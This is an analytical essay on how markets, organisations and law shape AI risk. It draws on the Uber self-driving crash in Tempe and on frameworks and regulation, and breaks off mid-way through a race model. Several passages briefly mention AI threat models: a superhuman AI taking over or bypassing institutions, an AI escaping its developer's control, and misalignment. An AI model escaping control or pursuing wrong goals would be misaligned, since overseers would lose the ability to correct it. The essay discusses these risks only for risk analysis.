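# How social structures shape the risks of advanced AI, and how to include them in risk analysis

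## What it means to say that social structures shape AI risk

The harm an artificial intelligence (AI) system does depends on both the system and its surroundings, which include the competitors its maker faces, the way the maker organises its staff, the law, the public bodies that supervise it, and the roads or networks on which it runs. Work on AI safety has mostly sorted dangers by their immediate cause. Accident risk is the risk that a system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended, and misuse risk is the risk that people use a system to do harm on purpose. Taking a structural perspective means also asking how incentives and surroundings produced the danger. The main example in the article that named this perspective is a road death in 2018. Investigators have since documented that death in unusual detail, so it is a useful case for seeing what the perspective adds.

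### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, was testing the car, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the fullest account of what the car did.

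The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph, which left enough time to stop. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and then kept switching between those labels and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It treated her as standing still or as moving along the next lane. Uber's engineers also had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks. It did not register an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

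From there the car did what Uber had designed it to do. The engineers had set the software to delay hard braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, because they worried about false alarms and expected the operator to step in. The operator got no alert when that second began. By the time it ended, braking within the limit the engineers had set could no longer prevent the collision. For that situation, the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown rather than full braking to reduce the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

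The Volvo came with its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Both were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on, using twenty variants of Herzberg's movements and assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided hitting her in seventeen variants and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

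The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Until the previous autumn, a second employee had ridden along to log the software's mistakes. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which it told investigators allowed it to run more test cars. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reported that the same two drivers could now cover twice as many miles. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The division had no safety department, and Arizona did not require companies to submit an application if they tested with a person in the car. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and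 Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

The evidence on careers and markets comes from Business Insider, not the NTSB. In November 2018 it published the accounts of seven current and former employees and material from internal documents. They described a division that spent some $600 million a year and trailed its rivals, and whose leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it. The leaders planned to win him over with a demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product document allowed one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration, and two days later engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. Some staff stood to earn bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Days before the crash, a lead safety driver complained to the unit's head about several issues, including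 the switch to one operator. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that a manager emailed executives in the same period to warn of safety problems. Khosrowshahi later told staff "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*, although he and the unit's head played down the press account.

The timing is suggestive, but the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email, since a car that brakes violently for a shadow can cause a crash behind it. Business Insider wrote only that a wish to please the boss may have played a part. Career pressure is therefore a plausible but unproven motive for the braking decision. The evidence on the second operator is stronger, because Uber itself gave investigators the commercial reason.

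### Accident, misuse or incentives

The crash resulted from Uber's decisions as well as from a failure of perception. The software did not recognise a woman with a bicycle, and better software could remedy that. But Uber had also chosen to delay braking, keep the Volvo system switched off and use a lone operator, and all three arrangements worked as it had decided. Treating the crash as an accident leaves those decisions out. In a statement attached to the findings, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, objected to the word "accident" and called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

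Misuse does not explain the Uber case. The operator broke a rule against using phones, but she did it to watch television, and nobody at Uber meant to hurt anyone. Arizona prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, as Smart Cities Dive reported.

Reading the crash as a product of incentives means asking why so many safeguards were missing at once. (A safeguard is any technical, organisational or legal arrangement that stops a danger from becoming harm or limits the harm.) Removing each one benefited the company, through fewer false alarms, a simpler installation or more cars for the same staff, and nobody outside the company charged it in advance for the added danger. Uber's later changes support this reading. Within nine months it had moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, dropped the one-second delay and put a second employee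 back in the car. The radar conflict had looked like a technical obstacle, but the company resolved it once it had a strong reason to work on it. The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because Uber also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, and false alarms matter less at low speed.

The crash also supplies an example for each of the basic terms.

| Term | Meaning | Example from Tempe |
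|---|---|---|
| Social structure | The lasting arrangements (markets, organisations, laws, public bodies, norms, infrastructure) that set what people can do and what it costs them | Arizona let companies test on its roads without applying |
| Hazard | Something able to cause harm | A car at 44 mph whose software could lose track of a pedestrian |
| Exposure | The people, systems and assets that a hazard can reach | Everyone on foot along Uber's test routes |
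| Vulnerability | How badly those people, systems or assets would suffer if the hazard reached them | The impact killed the pedestrian and left the operator unhurt |
| Amplify | To make the harm from a given hazard larger | Uber went from two employees per car to one |
| Dampen | To make the harm from a given hazard smaller | Pennsylvania's later guidance asked for a second employee, or extra training, above 25 mph |

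These terms also apply to more advanced systems. If an AI model can find flaws in software, that ability is the hazard, the computers that run the flawed programs are the exposure, and a hospital that cannot treat patients without its computers is highly vulnerable. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites work by Liu and colleagues that applies the same three terms to threats to humanity as a whole, as part of a shift away from seeing such threats only as single dramatic events.

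The same social structure can both amplify and dampen risk. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) associates each kind of institution with characteristic benefits and risks. An organisation that follows the logic of the market, for instance, may use its computing budget efficiently while leaving others to bear social and environmental harms. Similarly, Uber's push for more test miles exposed more faults in its software but also put more faulty cars on public roads.

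### The last step in the chain

Two political scientists, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), set out the structural perspective in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argue that accident and misuse accounts tend to cover only the last step in a causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. Policy then concentrates on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits. The chain is usually longer, so there are more places to intervene.

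They wrote nine months before the NTSB finished its investigation, when only its preliminary findings were public. Fortune (2018) had summarised those findings as a car that detected the woman while its automatic braking was disabled. They wrote that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to save her, and that engineers had turned that braking off for fear that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The NTSB's final findings were that perception did fail, that Uber's software recognised the emergency too late to stop within its own braking limits, and that the recorded reasons for the braking decisions were false alarms and radar interference. Their conclusion that better engineers alone would not have removed the danger still holds, but it now rests more on the lack of a second operator and a regulator than on engineers' fear of looking bad.

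Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural causes from others by asking whether the risk would change much if one agent behaved differently. An analyst using the accident or misuse perspective looks for one agent, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, whose different behaviour would have greatly reduced the chance of harm. The structural perspective starts from situations in which the risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

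A hypothetical example shows when the comparison holds. Suppose twenty skiers cross a slope and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of an avalanche is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Keeping one skier at home lowers it only to about 86 per cent, while making the slope gentler, so that each skier's chance is 1 per cent, lowers it to about 18 per cent. But if only two skiers cross the original slope, keeping one at home cuts the risk from 19 per cent to 10 per cent. The result of the test therefore depends on how many agents could set off the harm. If only two or three companies can create a danger, the conduct of one may change the risk substantially, unless a rival does what the cautious company declined to do.

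In Tempe, the test gives different results for the crash and for the risk across Uber's fleet. Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had watched the road, so the crash depended on one agent's behaviour. But a more diligent operator in that seat would have barely changed the odds that some Uber car would sooner or later hit somebody. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it checked infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. The NTSB also noted that researchers have consistently found that people are very bad at supervising reliable machines.

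The test also needs a limit on who counts as an agent. Its counterfactual should cover only people who act within rules they do not control, because someone with power over the rules can change the structure itself. Eight days after the crash, for example, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's self-driving tests in the state with a single order.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish two directions of influence. Existing structures act on AI, as market and career pressures may have done at Uber. Their military example is a remark by Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage in speed. This problem is harder to solve than the one in Arizona because no authority above states can set a common rule. AI also acts on structures. Better data processing might let one country locate another's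 missiles and submarines, and the fear of losing them could push even a defensive government to escalate first in a crisis. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system malfunctioned or took part in the fighting.

Later writers sometimes keep only one half of this. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, for example, defines structural risks as those that arise from the way a system shapes its broader environment, which is AI acting on structure. The main subject here is the reverse, structure acting on AI, because an analyst needs to understand it to estimate how much harm a given hazard will do. AI's effect on structures matters to that estimate mostly where it weakens the safeguards the estimate relies on.

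### A perspective and not a third category

Some influential documents treat "structural" risk as a third category alongside accident and misuse. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind lists structural risks separately but leaves them out of scope, reasoning that they are unlikely to have a single technical solution and may need a broader political discussion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places "systemic" risks beside misuse and misalignment (AI systems that pursue the wrong goals).

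Whittlestone and a co-author, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue that structure is first of all a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash was an accident with structural causes. The spread of language models that people then use for mass misinformation is misuse with structural causes, if reputational rewards or publication rules led researchers to release the models. It follows that asking what share of AI risk is structural makes little sense, since the shares would overlap. One can ask instead how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, or how far a change in incentives would reduce it. They do allow that someone could define a category of risks in which structural causes matter most, provided that the person says so and accepts a vague boundary. (Their own summary of the Uber case turns Herzberg into a passenger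 and repeats the worry about competitors as fact, a sign of how the story has simplified as it travelled.)

An analyst who treats structure as a separate category of risk, and then leaves it out, will take the remaining estimates of accident and misuse to be complete. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives an example of what those estimates can miss. It argues that researchers have often studied misalignment and misuse as abstract, isolated phenomena, which plausibly explains why so few noticed that aligning AI may make misuse easier. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user with bad aims. The paper also finds it plausible that many social factors lower both risks, and suggests that measures to reduce racing between developers may be one example.

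David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants to go further and drop the split between accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wants destruction. ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.) In his view, the typical case lies between the two. Most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

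Several readers disagreed with Krueger about what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" sounds to him more like saying nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some pair of terms for a distinction that newcomers often miss, between an AI that kills people because its operators wanted it to and one that kills people although they did not. Both replies seem right about usage, but Krueger also seems right that using only two categories hides the many cases of recklessness and negligence, such as the Tempe crash. "Accident risk" can still be a label for unintended behaviour as long as it implies no judgement about blame.

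Krueger also estimates that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He recommends the Effective Altruism Forum post as a primer, but that post rejects estimates of what proportion of the risk is structural. His estimate is easier to defend as a claim that incentives play a large part in most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

### A weak claim and a strong one

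People who say that social structures shape AI risk may mean either of two things. The weak claim is that structures affect every path from hazard to harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has a separate category for systemic risks, but it also makes a version of this claim by describing "risk amplifiers" that make every category of risk more likely and more severe. The weak claim is hard to deny, but an analyst cannot learn from it whether a given structure amplifies or dampens the harm, or by how much.

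The strong claim is that existing structures will contain most of the danger. This is a forecast, and it could be false even though the weak claim is true. The Tempe crash offers some support for it. After one death, Arizona suspended Uber's tests, Uber created a safety department, and Pennsylvania published testing guidance. Pennsylvania officials told investigators that the crash had influenced the guidance considerably. But twenty months later, Arizona still let other companies test the way Uber had. The corrections also came after the harm, and correcting afterward works only when the first failure is small enough to learn from.

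The conditions in Tempe were also favourable because the harm was immediate and it was clear which company's car had caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that evidence on the long-term effectiveness of developers' voluntary safety measures is limited. One well-documented car crash cannot show that the strong claim holds for such harms.

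There are roughly three views on the strong claim. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a normal technology, hold that institutions can contain its risks as it spreads gradually through the economy. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who warn of gradual disempowerment, hold that AI will weaken institutions as it replaces the human work and participation that keep them responsive to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect a superhuman AI to take over, hold that it would bypass institutions altogether. Krueger points out, however, that even Yudkowsky's scenarios are full of developers who race each other and teams who convince themselves to cut corners on safety.

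## Choosing what the analysis should cover

To judge whether institutions will contain a danger, an analyst must first decide which institutions to examine. The analysis can cover only the AI model, or extend to the deployed system (the model together with the software and people around it), the developer, the market in which developers compete, or society as a whole. A wider scope includes more causes, but the analysis takes longer and its estimates are rougher.

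### One hazard in two settings

Suppose that an AI model drafts answers to medical questions, and that one draft in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, such as a wrong dose. A hospital and a phone app both use the model, and each handles 100,000 questions a month. (All the figures in this example are hypothetical.)

At the hospital, a doctor reads every draft and catches nine errors in ten, so 10 of the 100 dangerous drafts each month reach patients. Patients' complaints lead the hospital and the developer to correct the fault within a month. The app sends its drafts straight to users and has no way to receive complaints, so the fault lasts a year. In total, 10 dangerous answers reach the hospital's patients and 1,200 reach the app's users. The hazard is the same in both places, and the 120-fold difference comes from the doctor's review (a factor of 10) and the complaints (a factor of 12).

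| Boundary | The hospital | The app |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One draft in 1,000 is dangerous | One draft in 1,000 is dangerous |
| Deployed system | A doctor reads each draft first | Drafts go straight to users |
| Developer | It hears about errors and corrects them | It hears nothing and corrects nothing |
| Market | Patients and insurers pay for a doctor's involvement | Rival apps are free, so paying doctors would price this one out |
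| Society | Professional bodies, courts and state agencies can act on a complaint | No outside body watches the app, and some users have no doctor |

With the widest boundary, the analyst should also compare the app with what users would have without it. For users who have no doctor, that may be no advice at all, so the analyst has to weigh the 1,200 dangerous answers against whatever good the other 1,198,800 did.

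A narrow boundary is sometimes enough. A developer choosing between two versions of the model might reasonably compare their error rates and leave the hospital out. But this comparison can mislead if doctors catch a smaller share of one version's errors. Suppose a new version makes 60 dangerous errors a month instead of 100, but writes so fluently that doctors catch three in four instead of nine in ten. Then 15 errors reach patients each month instead of 10, so the new version does more harm despite its better test results.

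### Templates for a wider analysis

The simplest template comes from disaster studies. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) defines existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. In its example, an earthquake is a risk only if buildings or institutions are in an earthquake zone and cannot withstand it. The paper also sorts vulnerabilities by origin. Some, such as the need for food and air, come with being human. Others exist because people failed to act, acted carelessly, or wanted the weakness, which correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. The lack of an asteroid defence is an omission. Keeping nuclear forces ready to launch on a warning from fallible sensors is an intended vulnerability, because the governments that do so accept a risk of accidents to deter attack.

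For the medical app, an analyst would ask who receives the drafts (exposure) and who would suffer most from a wrong one, perhaps people who take several medicines and have nobody to phone (vulnerability). The answers can suggest remedies that don't require changing the model, such as a telephone line staffed by nurses. Liu and colleagues also use the formula to argue that a modest hazard can cause a catastrophe in a fragile society. They make an exception for hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that makes the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. Someone who expects a superhuman AI to bypass institutions would presumably count it among these hazards.

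The same thing can fall under more than one of the formula's categories. Liu and colleagues list AI among the exposures of society and misaligned AI among the intended vulnerabilities, although misaligned AI would ordinarily be called a hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that multiplying factors such as capability, autonomy and access hides differences between the ways a catastrophe could happen. They prefer to trace each pathway and the barriers along it. The factors can also affect each other. If cheap AI drafts lead hospitals to employ fewer doctors, the technology has made patients more vulnerable, and multiplying three fixed numbers will not capture that effect.

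A second template covers effects of this kind. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) sorts structural risks into three groups by what causes what. In the first, a social arrangement leads to a dangerous use or release of AI, as when the norm of publishing software openly makes an untested model available to everyone. In the second, an AI system changes society, as he believes recommendation algorithms did by pushing users toward extreme content. The third consists of feedback loops. Companies that fear falling behind release systems sooner, governments with the same fear spend more on AI, and each gives the other a reason to hurry.

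At the hospital, the loop might start with a budget cut that gives doctors less time per draft. They come to rely on the drafts, managers conclude that fewer doctors can do the job, and the next cut is easier to justify. The template is useful for finding such loops but not for sorting their causes into groups. Kilian calls the classification a chicken-and-egg problem, since causes in each group set off causes in the others. An analyst should therefore not spend long on whether the budget or the software came first.

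Kilian also proposes an index of structural risk, modelled on the indices investors use for political risk. It would combine measures of how fast AI spreads, how far companies and armed forces build it into their work, whether policy is improving, and how dependent people and organisations have become. Simulations could start from those values. He says the index would measure social forces and would not quantify any particular risk, which seriously limits its use for making decisions. The hospital and the app would look alike on the measures of spread and adoption, although one lets through 120 times as many dangerous answers as the other.

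Adoption figures don't show why an organisation adopts AI or what would make it stop. Sarkar and Faik address this in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, published in February 2026. An institutional logic is a shared idea of what counts as a good reason for a decision. Members of a profession appeal to expertise, for instance, while companies in a market appeal to profit. The analyst first identifies the logics behind an organisation's choices by comparing its decisions with standard types, counting revealing phrases in its documents or interviewing its staff. The analyst then checks whether a stated principle actually guides decisions, whether the field that will use the system has barriers against the developer's way of thinking, and how the organisation responds to outside pressure. Finally, the analyst matches the logics with a catalogue of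 harms and removes the harms that existing arrangements prevent.

The most useful part is the check on professed principles. Sarkar and Faik call a logic "hijacked" if an organisation uses its language to persuade people but makes decisions as before. They suggest three signs that a principle is real: it lasts, it shapes how the organisation evaluates and holds people to account, and there is a procedure for cases where it conflicts with other aims. For example, a hospital may promise "clinical oversight" in its brochure. The analyst would look at whether doctors can reject a draft without falling behind, whether review continues through a busy winter, and who has the final say when a manager wants shorter queues.

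Sarkar and Faik's hypothetical example shows how easily the check can go wrong. A university hires a company to provide an AI tutor, and they conclude that professional and market reasoning are both genuinely at work, partly because the contract is long. But a long contract shows only that the business relationship will last, not that teaching standards will. The university also publicly describes the tutor as a complement to human tutors, while its planning documents anticipate savings on graduate students' labour, so the public description looks more like borrowed language. The recipe ends in a list of plausible harms without probabilities, and Sarkar and Faik leave a real case study to later work.

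All three templates can begin from a particular system, but some harms become visible only when very many people use AI at once. *Position: Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), defines sociopolitical risks as threats to a society's ability to express its interests and realise them through institutions. It argues that widespread deployment of AI with current capabilities can create these risks, for example by flooding government agencies with more material than they can handle.

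*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a working draft with a very similar definition, gives a method for finding these risks. It treats government as a loop in which the public makes demands, institutions process them, and the public reacts to the results. The analyst asks how AI could break each link. One example is a public consultation that checks everyone's identity. Officials have long read a well-argued comment as a sign that its writer cares and knows something about the issue. Once AI helps everybody write well, that sign means little, and officials may misread public opinion even though no comment is fake.

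The same thing could happen to the safeguard that cut the hospital's total by a factor of twelve. If patients use AI to write complaints, the complaints office may receive ten times as many, all of them fluent, and take much longer to find the few about wrong doses. Testing the medical model would not reveal this. But the draft lists only seven ways for institutions to fail and, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge, sets aside the possibility that lower costs will also allow new and better institutions. For example, the complaints office might use AI to sort its mail. An analyst who treats the list as complete will find many structures that amplify risk and few that dampen it.

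Hazard, exposure and vulnerability are the best starting point for analysing a single product with a measurable harm, because they lead most directly to numbers and remedies. The test for borrowed language is worth adding wherever an estimate relies on an organisation's promise. Feedback loops and the effects of mass use matter more as the period under study gets longer.

### What developers and regulators examine now

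AI companies mostly analyse risk by testing what their models can do. A developer picks a kind of harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon, works out which abilities of a model would make it easier, and tests for them. The developer promises extra safeguards if the model reaches a set level, known as a capability threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) finds that the leading companies' safety frameworks generally include such assessments. Chin reports agreement within the industry on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour. He considers risk management downstream of the models less mature.

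Thresholds are useful because a developer can measure an ability before anyone is harmed, and because it has direct control over the model, which it lacks over hospitals or courts. Their weakness is in accounting for the steps between ability and harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 31 per cent for its risk modelling, meaning its account of how harm would come about. The company had described only one pathway to harm from biological and chemical weapons. It had also called loss-of-control scenarios too speculative to specify precisely, but according to the evaluation, modelling them is still necessary.

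An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, objects more broadly to naming a capability as the hazard and then deriving its pathways to harm. It argues that good governance would start with the pathways and derive the hazard from them. In one of its examples, treating the broken levee as the hazard after Hurricane Katrina led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Liu and colleagues point out that the US government helped to restore people's exposure by giving them incentives to return to New Orleans while knowing that it remained unsafe.

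Working backward from harm suits harms that people have already suffered, because analysts have a record to trace. For a harm that has never happened, such as a pandemic started with an AI's help, they have little to trace, and capability tests may be the earliest evidence available. It makes sense to work both backward from harms and forward from capabilities, and to check whether the two meet. If a developer's pathway starts with a dangerous ability but no one can say which safeguards would have to fail before people died, the analysis still lacks the steps between the ability and the harm.

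According to *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act, the systemic risks of general-purpose models grow with their reach as well as their capabilities. Reach is close to what disaster researchers call exposure. The medical model has the same abilities in a trial with 50 patients as in an app with five million users, but the law would treat its systemic risk as greater in the app. The recital also lists conditions of misuse, the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools, all of which depend largely on how people use or deploy the model.

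The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, sets out a procedure for this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers of the most advanced models commit to identifying systemic risks and writing scenarios for each. They then gather information that does not depend on the model, test the model, model the risk, estimate it, and continue monitoring after release. Finally, they compare the result with criteria for acceptable risk and decide whether to proceed. Chin quotes the Code's definition of risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk from the model might materialise. According to him, the risks the Code names are cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

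The pathway requirement should lead developers to consider what happens in the world beyond the threshold, since a pathway to harm must continue past the model's output. But the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) states that the chapter is relevant only for providers of models and not for AI systems, though it also includes a principle of assessing risk in context. A developer can describe the hospital's doctors and complaints office in a scenario, but it cannot commit the hospital to keeping them.

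California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by the size and kind of incident. The definition, as enacted in September 2025, covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

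That definition gives developers a clear target, but it leaves out harm that accumulates. The app's 1,200 dangerous answers could injure far more than 50 people in a year, but one at a time, without any of the listed events taking place. Other laws may cover such injuries, but a developer can comply fully with SB 53's definition without mentioning the most likely way its product could hurt people.

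### Five questions to put to a risk report

The useful parts of the templates fit into five questions. Who has an incentive to cut safety? Who can stop deployment? What stands between capability and harm? What do several users or safeguards share, so that one failure could reach them all? What is AI itself changing? Developers of the most advanced models who follow the Code write a report on each model and its risks before placing the model on the market. That report is one of ten commitments in the Code's safety and security chapter, each with more detailed measures. Together, the ten commitments show how much a reader can expect to find on the five questions.

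| Question | What the commitments require | What the analyst still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Who has an incentive to cut safety? | The developer gives those who manage risk adequate resources and promotes a healthy risk culture | Whether bonuses, investors or a rival's release date reward haste |
| Who can stop deployment? | The developer decides, using criteria set out in its framework | Whether the people who apply the criteria can overrule those who want to launch |
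| What stands between capability and harm? | The developer models pathways and puts safety and security measures in place | How well safeguards run by others work, such as a doctor's review |
| What is shared? | No commitment names shared dependence | Which hospitals, apps and reviewers rely on the same model |
| What is AI itself changing? | The developer monitors the model after release and keeps its report up to date | Whether doctors are losing the time or skill to catch errors |

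The commitments are strongest on the model and the company's own procedures. The phrase "healthy risk culture" touches on incentives, but the commitments do not mention competition. The developer is no longer the only one who can decide to stop deployment. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by recalling models. A careful analyst would ask how quickly it could recall one, because a recall that takes a year would not have helped the users of the medical app.

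A developer's report is also weak evidence on some of the questions, even if its writers are honest. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites research on corporate self-regulation which found that companies lack the independence to monitor themselves well, and that their routines can filter out the risk information regulators want. The essay also cites scholars who think developers must do most of the work because nobody else has the expertise or resources. Both views can be right if different people answer different questions. The developer knows best what its model can do, but to assess incentives and the power to stop a launch, the analyst needs contracts, pay schemes, and staff who are free to speak. In the Tempe case, much of that evidence reached the public through investigators and journalists.

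### When to stop

The obvious objection to a wide scope is that the analysis never ends. A doctor's attention, for example, depends on the hospital's budget, which depends on taxes, which depend on an election. Scholars who favour a wide scope admit the difficulty. Liu and colleagues grant that their approach makes it harder to frame a response, and Kilian warns that a simulation with too many agents stops being useful. A developer could also spend a year mapping society and use the unfinished map as a reason to postpone a fix it already knows how to make.

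*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends mapping actors, incentives and feedback loops to find places where a small intervention would have a large effect, rather than trying to predict every outcome. This guides the analyst's search but does not set a point at which to stop. A stricter rule is to include a structure only if a plausible change in it would change the decision.

Suppose the hospital will use the medical model only if it expects no more than 20 dangerous answers to reach patients before a fault is corrected. Its present estimate is 10. If overworked doctors caught only half the errors, the estimate would rise to 50, so the analysis should include the doctors' workload. If corrections took three months, the estimate would be 30, so the analysis should include the complaints office too. If a new owner of the developer raised the error rate by a fifth, the estimate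 would be 12, so the hospital can leave ownership out.

When applying this rule, the analyst should test changes together if they are likely to share a cause. For example, a 50 per cent rise in the number of questions would increase the number of dangerous answers let through to 15, and so would a fall in the doctors' success rate from 90 to 85 per cent. Neither change alone would alter the decision, but together they would let through 22 or 23 dangerous answers. A staff shortage in the region could easily cause both changes.

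One clause of the Code already follows the same reasoning. It exempts a developer from the commitment to protect its model from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model for free, because thieves would gain little. The developer's obligation therefore depends on which models others have released.

The rule requires a rough estimate before the full analysis, and that estimate can be wrong. An analyst who can't estimate how much a structure might matter has a reason to keep it in and find out more, because not knowing the size of an effect isn't evidence that it is small. When the stakes are higher, the analyst should also count less likely changes as plausible. A hospital that can withdraw a faulty product next month may ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance that its complaints office breaks down, but a developer about to publish a model that can't be withdrawn should not ignore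 a similar chance that one of its own safeguards fails.

The rule also leads different people to include different things. The hospital can leave out the number of people in the region who have no doctor, because its own patients all have one. A regulator deciding whether to ban the app must include it, because it could determine whether a ban would prevent more harm than it caused.

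## Assessing incentives: competition, liability and insurance

To find out who has an incentive to cut safety, an analyst has to establish who gains from taking a risk and who bears the losses if it goes wrong. These are often different people. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision.

### A cost that someone else pays

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $50 million by releasing an AI model a month early, but the rush adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost people outside the company $8 billion. The expected damage is 1 per cent of $8 billion, or $80 million, so the early release leaves society as a whole $30 million worse off on average. The developer still gains $50 million, because other people bear the damage.

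Outsiders can benefit from an early release too. If customers valued the extra month at $40 million more than they paid for it, the release would bring $90 million in benefits against $80 million in expected damage, so it would be worth doing. An analyst needs to estimate both total benefits and expected damage before calling a launch reckless.

If the developer expected a court to make it pay for the whole accident, its expected bill would be $80 million, and it would wait. A conscientious developer might wait even if no court would make it pay. But a developer has more to lose by waiting when a rival may release first, and some researchers think this pressure could make even a developer that dreads an accident accept a high chance of one.

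### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal version of this argument. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, so taking more precautions puts a team at a disadvantage.

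Only the winning team's safety level, *s*, affects what happens next. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with haste. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

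Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. Suppose all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, and one of them considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when

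*s* = µ/(*en*),

and if that number is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

If µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level *s* of 2/2 = 1, and there is no danger. With five teams, *s* falls to 2/5 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. A small cut in safety gains each team as much as it did when there were two, but each of the five was less likely to win anyway, so it puts less at risk by making the cut.

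The paper also solves the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At µ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

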